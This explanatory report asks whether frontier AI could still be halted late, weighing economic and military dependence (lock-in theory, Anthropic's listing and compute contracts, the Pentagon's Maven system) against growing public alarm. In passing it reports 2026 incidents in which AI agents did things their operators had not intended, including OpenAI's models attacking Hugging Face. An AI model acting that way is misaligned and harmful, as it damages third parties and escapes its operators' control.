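# Can frontier AI still be stopped late? Growing dependence against growing visibility of the danger

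## What does it mean to stop AI late, and why do people disagree about it?

Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, together with the work of building their successors. A few companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, do most of that work. In March 2023 more than 1,000 researchers and technology experts signed an open letter asking every AI laboratory to pause the training of systems more powerful than OpenAI's GPT-4 for at least six months. The laboratories went on to train more powerful systems. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a milder request for a coordinated slowdown, which Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind publicly supported, according to AFP's *Is it possible to slow down the development of AI?* (2026). As of late 2026, the governments of the United States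 and China had refused to slow AI by regulation, according to Nautilus' *There is Still Time to Stall the AI Apocalypse*.

Between the letter and Amodei's call, AI became more useful, which should make it harder to stop, but also more frightening, which should make stopping it easier. Writers on the subject disagree about which grows faster, the usefulness or the fear.

### What a halt can stop, and who can impose it

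A halt is a deliberate stop, temporary or lasting, to training, releasing or using frontier AI. A halt to one of these activities may not stop the others.

In October 2026 more than two dozen researchers from Berkeley, Stanford, Oxford and elsewhere proposed changing the hardware to halt training, the process that produces a model, for perhaps ten years. Manufacturers would stop making chips that can train frontier models and switch to "inference-only" chips, which run existing models but are of no practical use for training new ones. Two of the researchers, William Fithian and Wesley Holliday, told Nautilus that people could keep asking questions of the models they already have.

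A halt to release keeps a finished model from the public, though its developer may still run it internally. In November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law under which a US regulator could ban the release of a model that proved too dangerous, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026). A halt to use goes further and switches off models that people already work with. For example, a government would impose one if it ordered its banks to disconnect an AI model after a cyberattack.

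A company can impose a halt on itself. Anthropic delayed pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November 2026 to January 2027. Amodei wanted the time to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour fits what its developers intend) and the security of its weights (the numbers that make up a trained model). *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) points out that customers kept the current models. Anthropic's smaller research runs also continued. Amodei still considered the delay "very substantial" in a race where American companies are rarely more than a few months apart (quoted in Krym, 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*).

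A single state can act through its own law. Members of the US Congress took up the idea of an "AI kill switch" after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, according to Platformer's *Congress proposes an AI kill switch*. A state that acts alone bears all the losses from stopping while others carry on. The campaign group PauseAI calls this a prisoner's dilemma in *Pausing AI development might go wrong. How to mitigate the risks?*, because the benefits of continuing are large and go to the country that continues, while the risks fall on everyone. PauseAI therefore wants several states to halt together under a treaty, with economic sanctions for those that break it and military force in extreme cases. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, an arrangement to slow AI would remain viable only if both the United States and China took part.

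What people would lose from a halt depends on whether it stops the use of AI models or the training of new ones. A bank that runs its customer service on an AI model would suffer at once from a halt to use, but might not notice a halt to training for a year or more. Fithian and Holliday rely on this difference when they argue that their plan would not crash the US economy. A halt to training could still hurt share prices, even if every existing model kept working. Optimism about AI was the main driver of stock market gains in the year to September 2026, according to AFP's *Slow the AI race?* (2026), and much of that optimism is presumably about models that do not exist yet.

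### Four terms

An attempt to stop AI is late if it comes after much of society has come to rely on AI, or when AI is close to capabilities that its developers may be unable to control. Either condition can hold without the other. A laboratory could approach such capabilities through a sudden advance while most firms still use AI for minor tasks. AI could also spread through the whole economy while its abilities level off before reaching that point.

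Dependence is how much people, firms and states would lose by doing without AI, or without its further progress. Two countries with the same models can have very different levels of dependence.

A technology is locked in when it is so hard to give up that it persists even when many people would prefer otherwise. In a city laid out for cars, for example, residents may dislike the traffic but have no other way to get to work. Dependence on a technology can grow for a long time without the technology becoming locked in.

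Salience is how much attention the public and decision-makers give an issue, as distinct from what they think about it. A voter may believe for years that AI is dangerous without that belief affecting her vote. If she then loses her job to AI, the issue may become much more salient to her even if her opinion stays the same.

### Two arguments about time

The dependence argument holds that waiting makes a halt harder. In its strongest form it runs as follows.

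1. Each year frontier AI brings in more revenue, gains more users and takes on more military work.
2. Everyone who gains from AI stands to lose from a halt, so the cost of a halt grows with revenue, use and military reliance.
3. The heaviest losses would fall on rich companies and on armed forces, and both have the means to press governments to let the work continue.
4. The will to stop rests on warnings about harms that most people have not felt, and such warnings gain ground slowly.

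Conclusion: the cost of stopping outgrows the will to stop, and a halt becomes less feasible with each year of delay.

Campaigners for a halt often argue that AI will become harder to stop, since this supports acting quickly. PauseAI expects delay to bring more investment, more lobbying against the campaign and a wider belief that a pause is impossible. David Krueger, an assistant professor at the University of Montreal and the founder of Evitable, a nonprofit that educates the public about AI risk, titled a USA Today article "No, AI isn't inevitable. We should stop it while we can". He says that company wealth, chips, data centres and the number of places where AI is part of the infrastructure all grow with each day of waiting. He adds that stopping takes time even after leaders have decided on it, since Washington would have to reach terms with Beijing and then bring in the rest of the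 world.

The visibility argument starts from the same growth in AI's abilities and arrives at the opposite conclusion.

1. Abstract warnings about a technology move few people, whatever the quality of the reasoning behind them.
2. As AI becomes more powerful, people meet its power and its harms directly, through lost jobs, cyberattacks and systems that act against their operators' wishes.
3. Direct experience moves many people, and it gives politicians both a reason to act and an electorate that will reward them for it.
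4. Dependence builds up gradually, whereas alarm can multiply within weeks of a bad event.

Conclusion: the will to stop outgrows the cost of stopping, and a halt becomes more feasible as AI becomes more powerful.

The history since 2023 gives this argument some support. The open letter dealt largely with future dangers, and no general pause followed. Nautilus recounts that alarm among AI insiders took off in September 2026, after incidents in which AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) did things their operators had not intended. One was the attack on Hugging Face. The heads of Anthropic and OpenAI called for regulation soon afterwards. But calling for regulation falls far short of a halt, and the scale of investment in the industry during the same months fits the dependence argument just as well. Anthropic raised $81.3 billion when it listed its shares on 19 November 2026,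 in what UA.News describes as the largest public offering in history. Eleven days later Amodei announced the six-week delay to pretraining. The new shareholders did not prevent it, but that is little evidence of how they would respond to a delay of six years.

Most of the premises are compatible. Supporters of the visibility argument can accept that revenue and military use are rising, and supporters of the dependence argument can accept that disasters get attention. They disagree about the fourth premise in each list, which concerns how quickly the will to stop can grow. Both sides also cite the same events. For example, replacing clerks with an AI model makes a firm more dependent on the model and the clerks angrier about it.

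### Writers who hold both

A person can therefore accept both arguments, and some of the people who have thought hardest about timing do. Michael Dickens is a clear example. He published *Pausing AI at human level seems harder than pausing ASAP* (Dickens, 2026) on 13 July 2026 as an addition to Katja Grace's case for pausing soon. He was answering people who want to delay a halt until AI reaches human level, because they think AI is not catastrophically dangerous before that point and that human-level systems would help with safety research. Dickens takes "human-level" to mean that an AI can do most jobs at least as well as skilled humans.

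He gives four reasons why a halt would be harder by then:

- Human-level AI would be so valuable that the temptation to continue would be intense, and industry lobbyists would fight a pause.
- An AI that can speed up safety research can also speed up the research that makes AI more powerful, and probably by more, because progress in capabilities is easier to measure. If one person with a good model could do what once took a team of specialists, inspectors would also struggle to find secret projects.
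- Some developers plan to stay ahead of less careful rivals and spend their lead on safety at the last minute. When that minute came they would be weighing a certain loss of profit against an uncertain catastrophe, and Dickens does not trust them to judge it fairly.
- Machines that replaced human labour would change society so much that no plan made beforehand could count on working.

Dickens then offers what he calls an important counterpoint, that the public already dislikes AI and would dislike it far more if it took people's jobs. Unemployment might create enough political will to outweigh the economic incentive to continue. He hopes it will, but still wants a pause as soon as possible.

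The concession addresses only his first reason. Anger about jobs could overcome lobbyists, but it would not by itself make a hidden research project easier to find. An angry public might, however, pay for more inspectors. Dickens doesn't estimate the size of either effect. He adds in a footnote that by the time campaigners have won political support and written the rules, "as soon as possible" may already mean "at human level". If so, supporters of an early halt could end up attempting a late one.

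Krueger also thinks the obstacles to stopping AI and the public will to stop it are both growing. He urges people to stop AI while they can, and after the US midterm elections in November 2026 he argued in *The midterms weren't really about data centers* that voters want a pause on AI itself (Krueger, 2026). He campaigns for a halt, so his reading of the election needs checking against polls and votes.

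### The Collingridge dilemma

The disagreement is older than modern AI. Its best-known version comes from *The Social Control of Technology* (1980) by David Collingridge, an academic at the University of Aston in England. He argued that while a technology is young, people can change it easily but do not know enough about its harmful effects to justify doing so. Once the effects are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*). Scholars call this the Collingridge dilemma.

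The UCLA Law Review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* explains the mechanism by separating knowledge from control. Knowledge means understanding the risks, which activities affect them and how. This knowledge comes late because many effects appear only after people have deployed a technology at scale and arranged their lives around it. Control means the technical skill, administrative capacity, legal authority and political support to act on that knowledge. Control weakens over time because groups with an interest in the technology form around it.

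Both arguments about AI fit Collingridge's dilemma. The dependence argument develops his point about control, and the visibility argument develops his point about knowledge, adding that people who know of a harm will want to act on it. The dilemma gives the order in which understanding and entrenchment arrive but doesn't compare their strength, so it doesn't determine which prevails once a technology is both well understood and deeply entrenched. Control that is "costly and slow" is also still possible. Genus and Stirling stress that Collingridge himself proposed remedies, such as keeping alternatives available and managing how deeply a technology becomes entrenched.

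Environmental history is evidence against the most pessimistic view of stopping AI late. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reports that advocates of pollution control often lost at first, then won as the damage grew and the remedies became cheaper. Industrial countries put millions of polluting cars on the road and cleaned them up afterwards. The article counts this as success only if there is no sudden collapse or irreversible damage to nature before the rules catch up. People who fear losing control of AI doubt that the same condition holds for AI. Drivers also kept their cars, while a halt to AI would require more than switching to a cleaner version. The article lists diffuse, expansive and weakly defined technological capabilities among the hardest to manage, and frontier AI fits that description rather well.

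### What would decide the matter

A halt is feasible when those able to order it are willing to bear greater losses than it would cause, and it lasts only as long as that remains true. A short burst of alarm might last long enough for a company to postpone a training run but be far too short for a treaty, which PauseAI thinks could take many years to go from first protests to legal force. Ordinary legislation is slow too. Almost three years passed between the launch of ChatGPT in November 2022 and the passage of SB 53, a fairly light transparency law in California. Transformer's *Dario Amodei’s warnings don’t add up* cites that delay to criticise Amodei's own answer to the timing problem, which was to begin with transparency and leave binding rules for later.

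Whether W can exceed C for long enough depends on several questions of fact:

- How fast does C rise as dependence grows, and does it rise as fast for a halt to training as for a halt to use?
- How much do firms, households and armed forces depend on AI already?
- Do visible harms raise W, and does alarm among the public reach the people who could order a halt?
- When governments see how powerful AI has become, do they hold back, or do they start racing, speeding up development or cutting precautions for fear that a rival will get there first?
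- Will convincing evidence of danger arrive while a halt is still affordable?
- Can governments and companies do anything now that would keep C low later?

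## How does dependence on a technology make it hard to stop?

Long before frontier AI existed, economists and historians studied why societies stay with technologies such as keyboards, power grids and cars. They mostly wanted to know why a better technology fails to replace a worse one, which is a different problem from stopping a technology altogether. Still, they explain how stopping could become harder each year, which is the claim behind the dependence argument.

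### Increasing returns to adoption

Many technologies become more useful as more people adopt them. Engineers learn from experience and improve the design, and users gain from having the same equipment as everyone else. Economists call this increasing returns to adoption. *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events* (Arthur, 1989) shows how it can lock an economy into one technology by chance.

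Two new technologies, A and B, compete to replace an old one. Adopters arrive one at a time, in an order that nobody can predict. Half of them prefer A and half prefer B. Each adopter takes whichever technology is worth more to her when she arrives, and keeps it.

Suppose that a B-lover gets 8 from B and 5 from A, and that each existing user of a technology adds 0.1 to its value. For her:

- A is worth 5 + 0.1 × (number of A users)
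- B is worth 8 + 0.1 × (number of B users)

A B-lover begins with a preference of 3 for B. A lead of 30 users for A cancels that preference, since 30 × 0.1 = 3. Once A leads by more than 30, even B-lovers choose A. If A-lovers prefer A by the same amount, they choose B when it leads by more than 30.

As long as neither side leads by more than 30, everyone picks her favourite, so the lead goes up or down by one with each arrival, as if decided by a coin toss. The lead will always pass 30 in one direction or the other eventually, which takes 961 arrivals on average with these numbers. After that everyone chooses the leader, and the lead grows with each arrival. A and B are equally good in this example, so only the order of arrival decides which of them wins. Arthur compares this to the first drivers on an island, who do not care which side of the road they drive on. A dog running into the road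 might push a few of them to one side, and in the end everybody drives there.

Reversing the outcome becomes more expensive with time. When A leads by 40, a B-lover is better off with A by only 1, so a subsidy of slightly more than 1 would persuade her to choose B. When A leads by 500, the subsidy would have to exceed 47, even though her tastes are the same. Arthur concluded that small subsidies cannot revive a technology that has lost, while large ones can swing the whole market and drive out the winner.

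Lock-in does not always follow. Arthur notes that both technologies can survive if extra users eventually stop adding value. Expectations can strengthen lock-in, because people who think one technology will win have a reason to choose it early. Something similar may happen with AI if officials never try to stop it because they believe nobody can. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) opens with a remark by Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen that technology may not drive history, but influential people's belief that it does has consequences.

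### Skills and fallbacks

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, the economic historian Paul David (1985) traces the layout to Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer who rearranged the keys of his typewriter to stop its metal arms from jamming. At the start of the 1880s, Americans owned little more than 5,000 QWERTY machines, and rival designs that did not jam were coming onto the market. Then inventors developed touch typing for the QWERTY layout.

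A typewriter was now worth much more to an office that could hire people trained on its layout. As more typists learned QWERTY, offices had more reason to buy QWERTY machines, which in turn gave more typists a reason to learn it. Manufacturers could rearrange keys cheaply, but typists could not easily retrain, so between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of rival designs began to offer QWERTY.

David also explains why employers did not pay for retraining. A typist could take her new skill to another firm, so the employer who paid for it might never benefit. The same reasoning suggests that an economy may lose the skills it would need during a halt to AI. For example, a law firm might use an AI model for the work junior lawyers used to do. Society might be safer if the firm kept training juniors, but the firm would bear the cost and its competitors could hire them away. If every firm reasons like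 this, the profession could run short of experienced lawyers within a decade or two.

People can also lose the physical systems they would fall back on. *Momentum*, an essay on large technical systems, describes how Americans who took up the car built remote suburbs and dismantled public transport, so they could no longer return to their dense old cities with good bus and trolley services.

Halting the use of an AI model is more disruptive once a firm has lost its fallback. In the first year after adopting the model, the firm can return the work to the people who did it before, so it loses only the difference between the model's work and theirs. Once those people have retired, the firm must manage without them or the model until it has trained others. Older models could reduce the disruption if the halt covered only the newest ones.

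### Momentum and institutions

The historian Thomas Hughes used the term "technological momentum" for the tendency of large systems to keep growing in the direction they started. In his history of electric power, manufacturers first invested in plants to make the equipment. Colleges then taught the new technology, research institutes worked on its problems, and more and more engineers and workers built their careers on it. By then, many people wanted the system to grow.

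The Frailest Thing's *Does Technology Drive History?* describes momentum as a middle position between the belief that technology determines history and the belief that society determines technology. In *We Get the Technology We Deserve*, an American Heritage interview, Hughes calls technology quite tamable and recalls that small-town councils in Victorian England held up electrification for many years. Those councils, however, were resisting a system that few people relied on yet.

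Governments can add to the momentum. Unruh (2000), in *Understanding carbon lock-in*, argues that fossil fuels persist because technologies and institutions reinforce each other, in what he calls a techno-institutional complex. One of his examples is American roads. The government builds roads, people drive more, and the tax on their fuel pays for more roads. Motorists' clubs and makers of cement, rubber and paving bricks lobby for still more. Unruh also cites the economist John Kenneth Galbraith, who thought that unions and large producers end up on the same side because both rely on the system continuing to expand.

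Unruh observes that governments usually support the system rather than any particular firm. The United States sued General Motors for breaking competition law while continuing to extend the road network. A government could likewise fine AI companies for misconduct while helping them find electricity for new data centres. Political hostility to AI companies is therefore weak evidence that a state is willing to halt AI.

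This account leaves some room for a halt, because Unruh regards lock-in as persistent but not permanent. He lists technologies that people eventually abandoned, including whale oil and the vacuum tube. Unruh (2002) later suggests that escape from carbon lock-in may require forces from outside the system. For AI, a serious accident might be such a force. Fossil fuels may also be unusually hard to abandon. *Carbon Lock-In*, by Seto, Davis and colleagues, attributes their entrenchment partly to high capital costs and long-lived infrastructure. AI also has high capital costs, but its chips become outdated much faster than power stations do.

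However, people gave up whale oil because they had something better to burn. Halting AI would mean giving up a technology that has no better replacement.

### Concentrated losses and scattered gains

Even if a halt would benefit most people, the few who stand to lose may be better organised. In *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965), the economist Mancur Olson argues that members of a large group usually do not act on a shared interest, even if they all agree on the goal. Each of them would enjoy the result whether or not she helped, and her own contribution would make almost no difference. Small groups are more likely to act, because one member's share of the benefit may be worth the effort.

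Suppose a halt would cost five companies $20 billion each and benefit 300 million people by $1,000 each. The total gains would be three times the total losses. A company could sensibly spend $1 billion on lobbying if that raised the chance of defeating the halt by more than five percentage points. For a citizen, giving $100 to the campaign for a halt would be worthwhile only if it raised the chance of a halt by more than ten percentage points. A $100 donation cannot do that, so a citizen who considers only her own interests would not give.

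Unruh applies similar reasoning to climate policy, where everyone suffers the damage and a few industries bear the costs of preventing it. Campaigners for a halt to AI face the same difficulty, but Olson's argument does not show that they must fail. Olson himself says it is not particularly useful for studying religious and philanthropic groups, and people who fear that AI will kill their children may act from similar motives. Voting also takes far less effort than running a campaign, so a large group that does not organise can still win an election. And AI companies are rivals, so one of them may support a restriction that hurts its competitors more than itself.

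### Replacing a technology and halting one

Arthur's adopters each choose alone between rival technologies. A halt, whether ordered by a government or reached by agreement, removes one option for everyone, so part of the problem disappears. No single driver on Arthur's island can safely switch to the other side of the road, but a government can order all drivers to switch on the same night. David likewise thinks that "decentralized decision making" keeps QWERTY in use, and a government could overcome that by decree.

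No government has such authority over other states, so at that level choices are decentralised again. A country that halts alone is a little like a single driver who switches to the other side of the road.

An order also doesn't reduce what people lose. When all the drivers on Arthur's island change sides together, the new side soon works as well as the old one, so their losses are mostly temporary. People who had to stop using frontier AI would go back to older software and human labour, which would improve somewhat with renewed use, but probably not enough to make up the difference.

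A halt to AI costs more after companies have built their data centres. Suppose a company is considering a data centre that would cost $10 billion to build and then earn $2 billion a year, after running costs, for ten years. A halt before construction would forgo $20 billion of earnings but save the $10 billion, so it would cost $10 billion (ignoring interest). A halt just after construction would cost the full $20 billion, because the $10 billion spent on building could not be recovered.

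Economists call such money a sunk cost. A rational decision-maker ignores it and counts only what she can still gain or lose. But the investment has made a halt more expensive, because she would give up earnings she can now get without paying to build. Liebowitz and Margolis similarly argue in *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History* that a firm is right to keep its old machines if running them costs less than buying and running new ones.

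Politicians are less likely to ignore sunk costs. A minister who subsidised the data centre would have to explain to voters why it stood empty, and might oppose a halt for that reason alone. Debts differ from sunk costs because lenders still expect to be repaid. If the company had borrowed to build, a halt would hurt its lenders. Most of their loss would already be counted in the $20 billion, but a default could do further damage if it caused the failure of banks that also lend to other businesses.

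### Services and progress

People can depend on existing AI services or on continued progress in AI. A hospital that uses a model to write up patients' notes depends on an existing service. An investor who bought shares expecting much better models depends on continued progress, even if she never uses AI herself. So does a chip maker that has expanded its factories to meet future orders, or a state whose military plans assume that it will stay ahead of its rivals.

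The two groups would resist different halts.

| Halt to | People who depend on existing services | People who depend on continued progress |
|---|---|---|
| Use | Lose the service at once | Lose the revenue that pays for new models |
| Release | Keep the models they have | Lose sales of new models, though developers can still use them internally |
| Training | Keep the models they have, which gradually become outdated | Lose most of what they were counting on |

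Dependence on services is thus the main obstacle to halting use, while dependence on progress is the main obstacle to halting training. The likely opponents of a halt to training are a fairly small number of companies, investors and officials with a great deal at stake, whom Olson would expect to organise. Users of a service about to disappear would be harder to organise but would have far more votes.

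Chip makers fall somewhere between the two groups. Running existing models also takes chips, so manufacturers would still have a market, though perhaps a smaller one, after a switch to the inference-only chips that Fithian and Holliday propose.

Halting the training of new models could end existing services if an AI company covers its losses with money from investors who are betting on future models. Those investors might leave, and the company might then go bankrupt. But a company that stopped training at the same time as all its competitors would save a large expense without losing customers to a better model. Which effect is larger depends on how profitable the existing services are. A halt would also have to allow some maintenance, such as security fixes, or the services would deteriorate.

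The two kinds of dependence need not grow together. Investors can put enormous sums into a technology before many people use it, so a halt to training may be expensive from early on. If progress later slowed and investors lowered their expectations, halting training could become cheaper even as firms relied more heavily on the models they already had. But slower progress would also weaken the case for stopping.

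### Is lock-in real?

The main objection to this argument is that writers often assert lock-in without proving it. Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, re-examined the typing experiments and found almost no evidence that QWERTY is worse than Dvorak, its best-known rival. David had repeated an advertising claim that Dvorak makes typing 20 to 40 per cent faster, but ergonomic studies found an advantage of roughly 2 to 6 per cent. If QWERTY is about as good as Dvorak, its survival does not show that a market is stuck with a worse technology.

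Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis give a similar account of video recorders. They found little technical difference between VHS and Sony's Betamax, which many people remember as the better format that lost. The main difference was that VHS used a larger cassette and could record for longer, as buyers wanted.

Liebowitz and Margolis also question Arthur's theory. In one of Arthur's examples, technology A is better for the first adopters but B would be better if many people chose it, and everyone ends up with A. Liebowitz and Margolis imagine A and B as two towns competing for 100 firms. A landowner in town B could pay the first firms to come and recover the money later through higher rents. On Arthur's figures, he could afford to spend up to 2,090, against 1,450 for a landowner in town A, so the better town should win. They argue that markets stay with an inferior choice only if somebody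 knows a better one is available and nobody finds a way to profit from it, which they think is rare. Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan looked for such cases in laboratory markets in 2009 and found none, according to Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021). However, laboratory markets don't reproduce the commitment people make when they build factories or spend years learning a trade.

Some still defend QWERTY as an example of how chance can shape a technology. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability*, used probability theory and electronic searches to test stories about the keyboard's origins, and found strong support for the view that particular historical circumstances shaped its development. This supports David and Arthur's account of how QWERTY won, but does not show that it beat a better keyboard.

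Dependence can obstruct a halt even if the market made no mistake. QWERTY would be expensive to abandon even if it were the best keyboard layout. Liebowitz and Margolis accept that past choices often bind people like this, and that some prove regrettable and costly to change. They deny only that this shows an error that someone could have profited from correcting.

Their remedy also depends on somebody being able to collect the gains from a better choice, as the landowner in town B does through rent. Nobody could charge the whole world, including people not yet born, for preventing an AI catastrophe. Fossil fuels raise the same problem, because buyers do not pay for the damage that burning them does to others. Unruh cites an estimate that governments were still subsidising these fuels by about $200 billion a year in the 1990s, when evidence of the harm was already substantial.

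But the objection does defeat one version of the dependence argument, which treats widespread use as proof that people can no longer stop using AI. People may use AI simply because its benefits to them outweigh its drawbacks, and they might give it up if they came to see it as more dangerous. Anyone who says that AI is becoming locked in has to show how much people would lose without it and how quickly that loss is growing.

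## How dependent are economies and armed forces on AI today?

Companies are spending far more on AI than customers pay for it. After their first-quarter results, Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, 77 per cent more than in 2025, according to Financial Times figures that Tom's Hardware reported. In October, Anthropic's revenue was running at $81 billion a year, according to Khaleej Times' *Anthropic raises record $81 billion in IPO at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). OpenAI had reportedly told investors that its revenue had reached $50 billion a year.

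The comparison is rough, because the four companies also build for ordinary cloud computing and have AI customers of their own, and a data centre can run existing models as well as train new ones. But the companies are expanding faster than today's demand would justify. Much of the spending is a bet on future demand, so it shows dependence on continued progress more than on existing services.

### Investment and growth

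The US economy grew at an annual rate of 3.4 per cent in the third quarter of 2026, according to the first official estimate. *US Economic Growth Jumps on Massive AI Investment* (Rainey, 2026) reports that business investment grew at 12.7 per cent, its fastest rate since 2020, and investment in computers and related equipment at 37.4 per cent. A halt to training would remove one of the main reasons to buy new computers, so most of this growth might seem to depend on training continuing.

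The loss would be smaller than that, because the United States imports much of the equipment and GDP counts only domestic production. If a company spends $100 million on Taiwanese chips and $20 million on American builders, statisticians record $120 million of investment and subtract $100 million of imports, so GDP rises by $20 million. In the third quarter, investment in computers and software added about as much to US growth as imports of computers and chips took away, according to Econbrowser's *Accounting for AI Expenditures and Imports, Revised* (2026). That calculation doesn't separate out the construction of data centres and power stations, which probably does more for the domestic economy.

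Subtracting imports of AI equipment from GDP mostly cancels equipment that statisticians have already counted as investment. Some commentators go too far and conclude from the subtraction that AI investment is holding the economy back. Kommersant's *Импорт оборудования для ИИ в третьем квартале снизил рост ВВП США*, for example, bases this conclusion on an estimate that these imports took about 1.5 percentage points off US growth, which officials had by then revised up to 4.3 per cent. If American companies stopped buying chips, investment and imports would fall together, and Taiwan and other exporters would bear much of the direct loss.

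Share prices may matter more to Americans than chip purchases do. Consumer spending grew at 3.8 per cent in the third quarter, while total wages rose only 0.6 per cent in a year after inflation. The National Memo's *Third-Quarter Growth Driven By AI Bubble Still Leaves Economy Vulnerable* attributes part of the gap to richer households spending their stock market gains. If so, a fall in AI shares would hurt restaurants and car dealers, even those that don't use AI.

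The boom also hurts parts of the economy that might gain from a halt to training. Housing investment fell by 3.3 per cent in the quarter, and The National Memo reports that businesses in several parts of the country cannot find construction workers. Some of the people who now build data centres could build houses instead, although the shift would take time.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic's prospectus is the most detailed public account of what investors in an AI company are relying on. In its November listing, the company and some existing shareholders sold 980 million shares at $83 each, for a total of about $81 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX set in June. Seven technology companies agreed to buy another $26 billion of shares, including $10 billion each for Google and Nvidia, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Takes Anthropic to Wall Street in Record $81 Billion IPO*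 (2026).

The price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, or more than 18 times its annual revenue at October's rate. Investors would hardly pay that much for the current business alone. The prospectus warns that success depends largely on continuing to develop the most advanced models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Models less than six months old brought in more than 80 per cent of revenue in a recent quarter, according to Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks*.

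That last figure overstates what Anthropic would lose if every company stopped training at once, since its customers would have no newer model to switch to. But if a halt covered only the largest training runs, cheaper competitors could catch up, and the leading companies would lose the advantage they charge for. Open models, which anyone can download, trail the best closed ones by about four months, according to an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI, cited in Yeni Şafak.

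In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan to have AI build better AI. On this reading, the company says it will lose to its rivals otherwise and will not slow the frontier by itself. Amodei's six-week delay to pretraining slowed development slightly more than that reading suggests. He could order it because the founders largely control the company through a special class of share. Shareholders who dislike a halt can sell or lobby politicians, but they will struggle to outvote him. The founders also have money at stake, since together they own about 10 per cent of the company, worth roughly $150 billion at the offer price, according to The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO*.

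OpenAI has no public shareholders yet. Altman called September 2026 an "ill-advised moment to go public", and Garfinkle (2026) reports that market conditions were not the reason for delaying the listing (*Sam Altman says OpenAI’s IPO window has been pushed to 2027*). Berkowitz and Phifer (2026) connect the delay to growing fear of AI catastrophe (*OpenAI delaying IPO amid AI safety concerns, Sam Altman says*). By 4 November, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, thought the company would probably be ready to list in 2027, according to UA.News (*OpenAI may be ready for IPO in 2027, Brockman says*).

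### Bills that fall due whatever happens

AI companies have promised to pay for computing power years in advance. Anthropic reported commitments of about $895 billion at the end of September, almost all for computing and infrastructure. Some of these may be easier to cancel than others. Using an earlier version of the company's prospectus, Yeni Şafak counted at least $417 billion that Anthropic would owe however its business went, and said that cancellable and planned contracts could nearly double that total.

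Anthropic has agreed to rent chips from SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, for about $3.1 billion a month once all the capacity is ready, which Anthropic expected in December 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*. That is almost half of what Anthropic earned each month at October's rate. Its revenue depends on how much customers use its models, while many of its costs are fixed. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that slower growth could therefore leave it short of cash and raise the risk of default, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

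These contracts affect whether existing services would survive a halt to training. From its operations, Anthropic made $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and lost $567 million in the third, on revenue of $17 billion, so it was roughly breaking even while still paying for research. Its reported net loss of $80.7 billion for the first half of the year makes it look more dependent on new investors than it was. According to thezvi, about $72 billion of that loss came from accounting changes that followed the rise in the company's value.

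Existing services could thus probably pay for themselves if training stopped. The danger is that Anthropic would still owe rent on chips it had meant to use for training. It could use them to serve customers instead, if there were enough demand. A government that ordered a halt could also release AI companies from their contracts, but that would shift the loss to the data centres' owners and their lenders.

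### Wide use and thin results

About 22 per cent of US firms told the Census Bureau in July 2026 that they used AI, so most US firms would notice little if all AI models disappeared. Large companies have gone further. In McKinsey's August 2026 survey, 40 per cent of those with revenue above $1 billion were scaling up their use of AI agents. But only 37 per cent of respondents reported any effect on earnings, the same share as a year earlier.

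Both surveys cover existing services, and they suggest that dependence on these is still shallow in most places. A firm whose accounts show no effect from AI would not lose much this year by giving it up, though it might lose benefits that the accounts don't show. For example, competition may have forced it to pass the savings on to customers, or staff may be spending the time they save on work that has yet to pay off.

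Some customers depend on AI more than the average firm does. Anthropic had 11,900 customers who each brought in at least $100,000 a year by the end of September, up from just over 1,500 at the end of 2025. Customers do not necessarily stay with one company's models. On Vercel, a platform for software developers, open models handled 13 per cent of text traffic in April and more than half in August, although Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Developers who can change models within four months do not depend on any one supplier, but they may still be unable to work without any AI model.

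The heaviest users are probably the AI companies themselves. Anthropic said in *When AI builds itself* in June that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code the company merged in May, up from a few per cent before February 2025. This is the company's own figure, and it doesn't measure Claude's share of the work, since people still decide what to build and check the result. Still, a halt to AI use that included the laboratories would slow the development of the next models even if training remained legal.

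### The Maven Smart System

The clearest case of military reliance on AI is the Maven Smart System, software from the defence company Palantir that combines satellite images, drone video and other intelligence and picks out possible targets. About 50,000 people in the US military used it in January 2026, before the war with Iran. By September the number was over 100,000, according to the Pentagon official James Mazol (Harper 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*). Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* reported just over 20,000 active users in March, and the figures may differ so much because Mazol included people who have access but rarely log in. In October the Marine Corps opened the system to all its commands (Terrill 2026, *US Marine Corps makes Maven available service-wide*).

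Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces to strike 13,000 targets in 38 days. Tom's Hardware relays a report that about 20 people in one Army corps used Maven to match the targeting output of a 2,000-person cell from the Iraq war. An army that no longer trained enough people to do this work without Maven would find it hard to stop using it.

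The Pentagon is also losing older software it could fall back on. In ExecutiveGov's *Cameron Stanley*, Stanley says Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems. Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026) reports that in March, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg ordered officials to make Maven a "program of record", which brings stable long-term funding, by the end of September.

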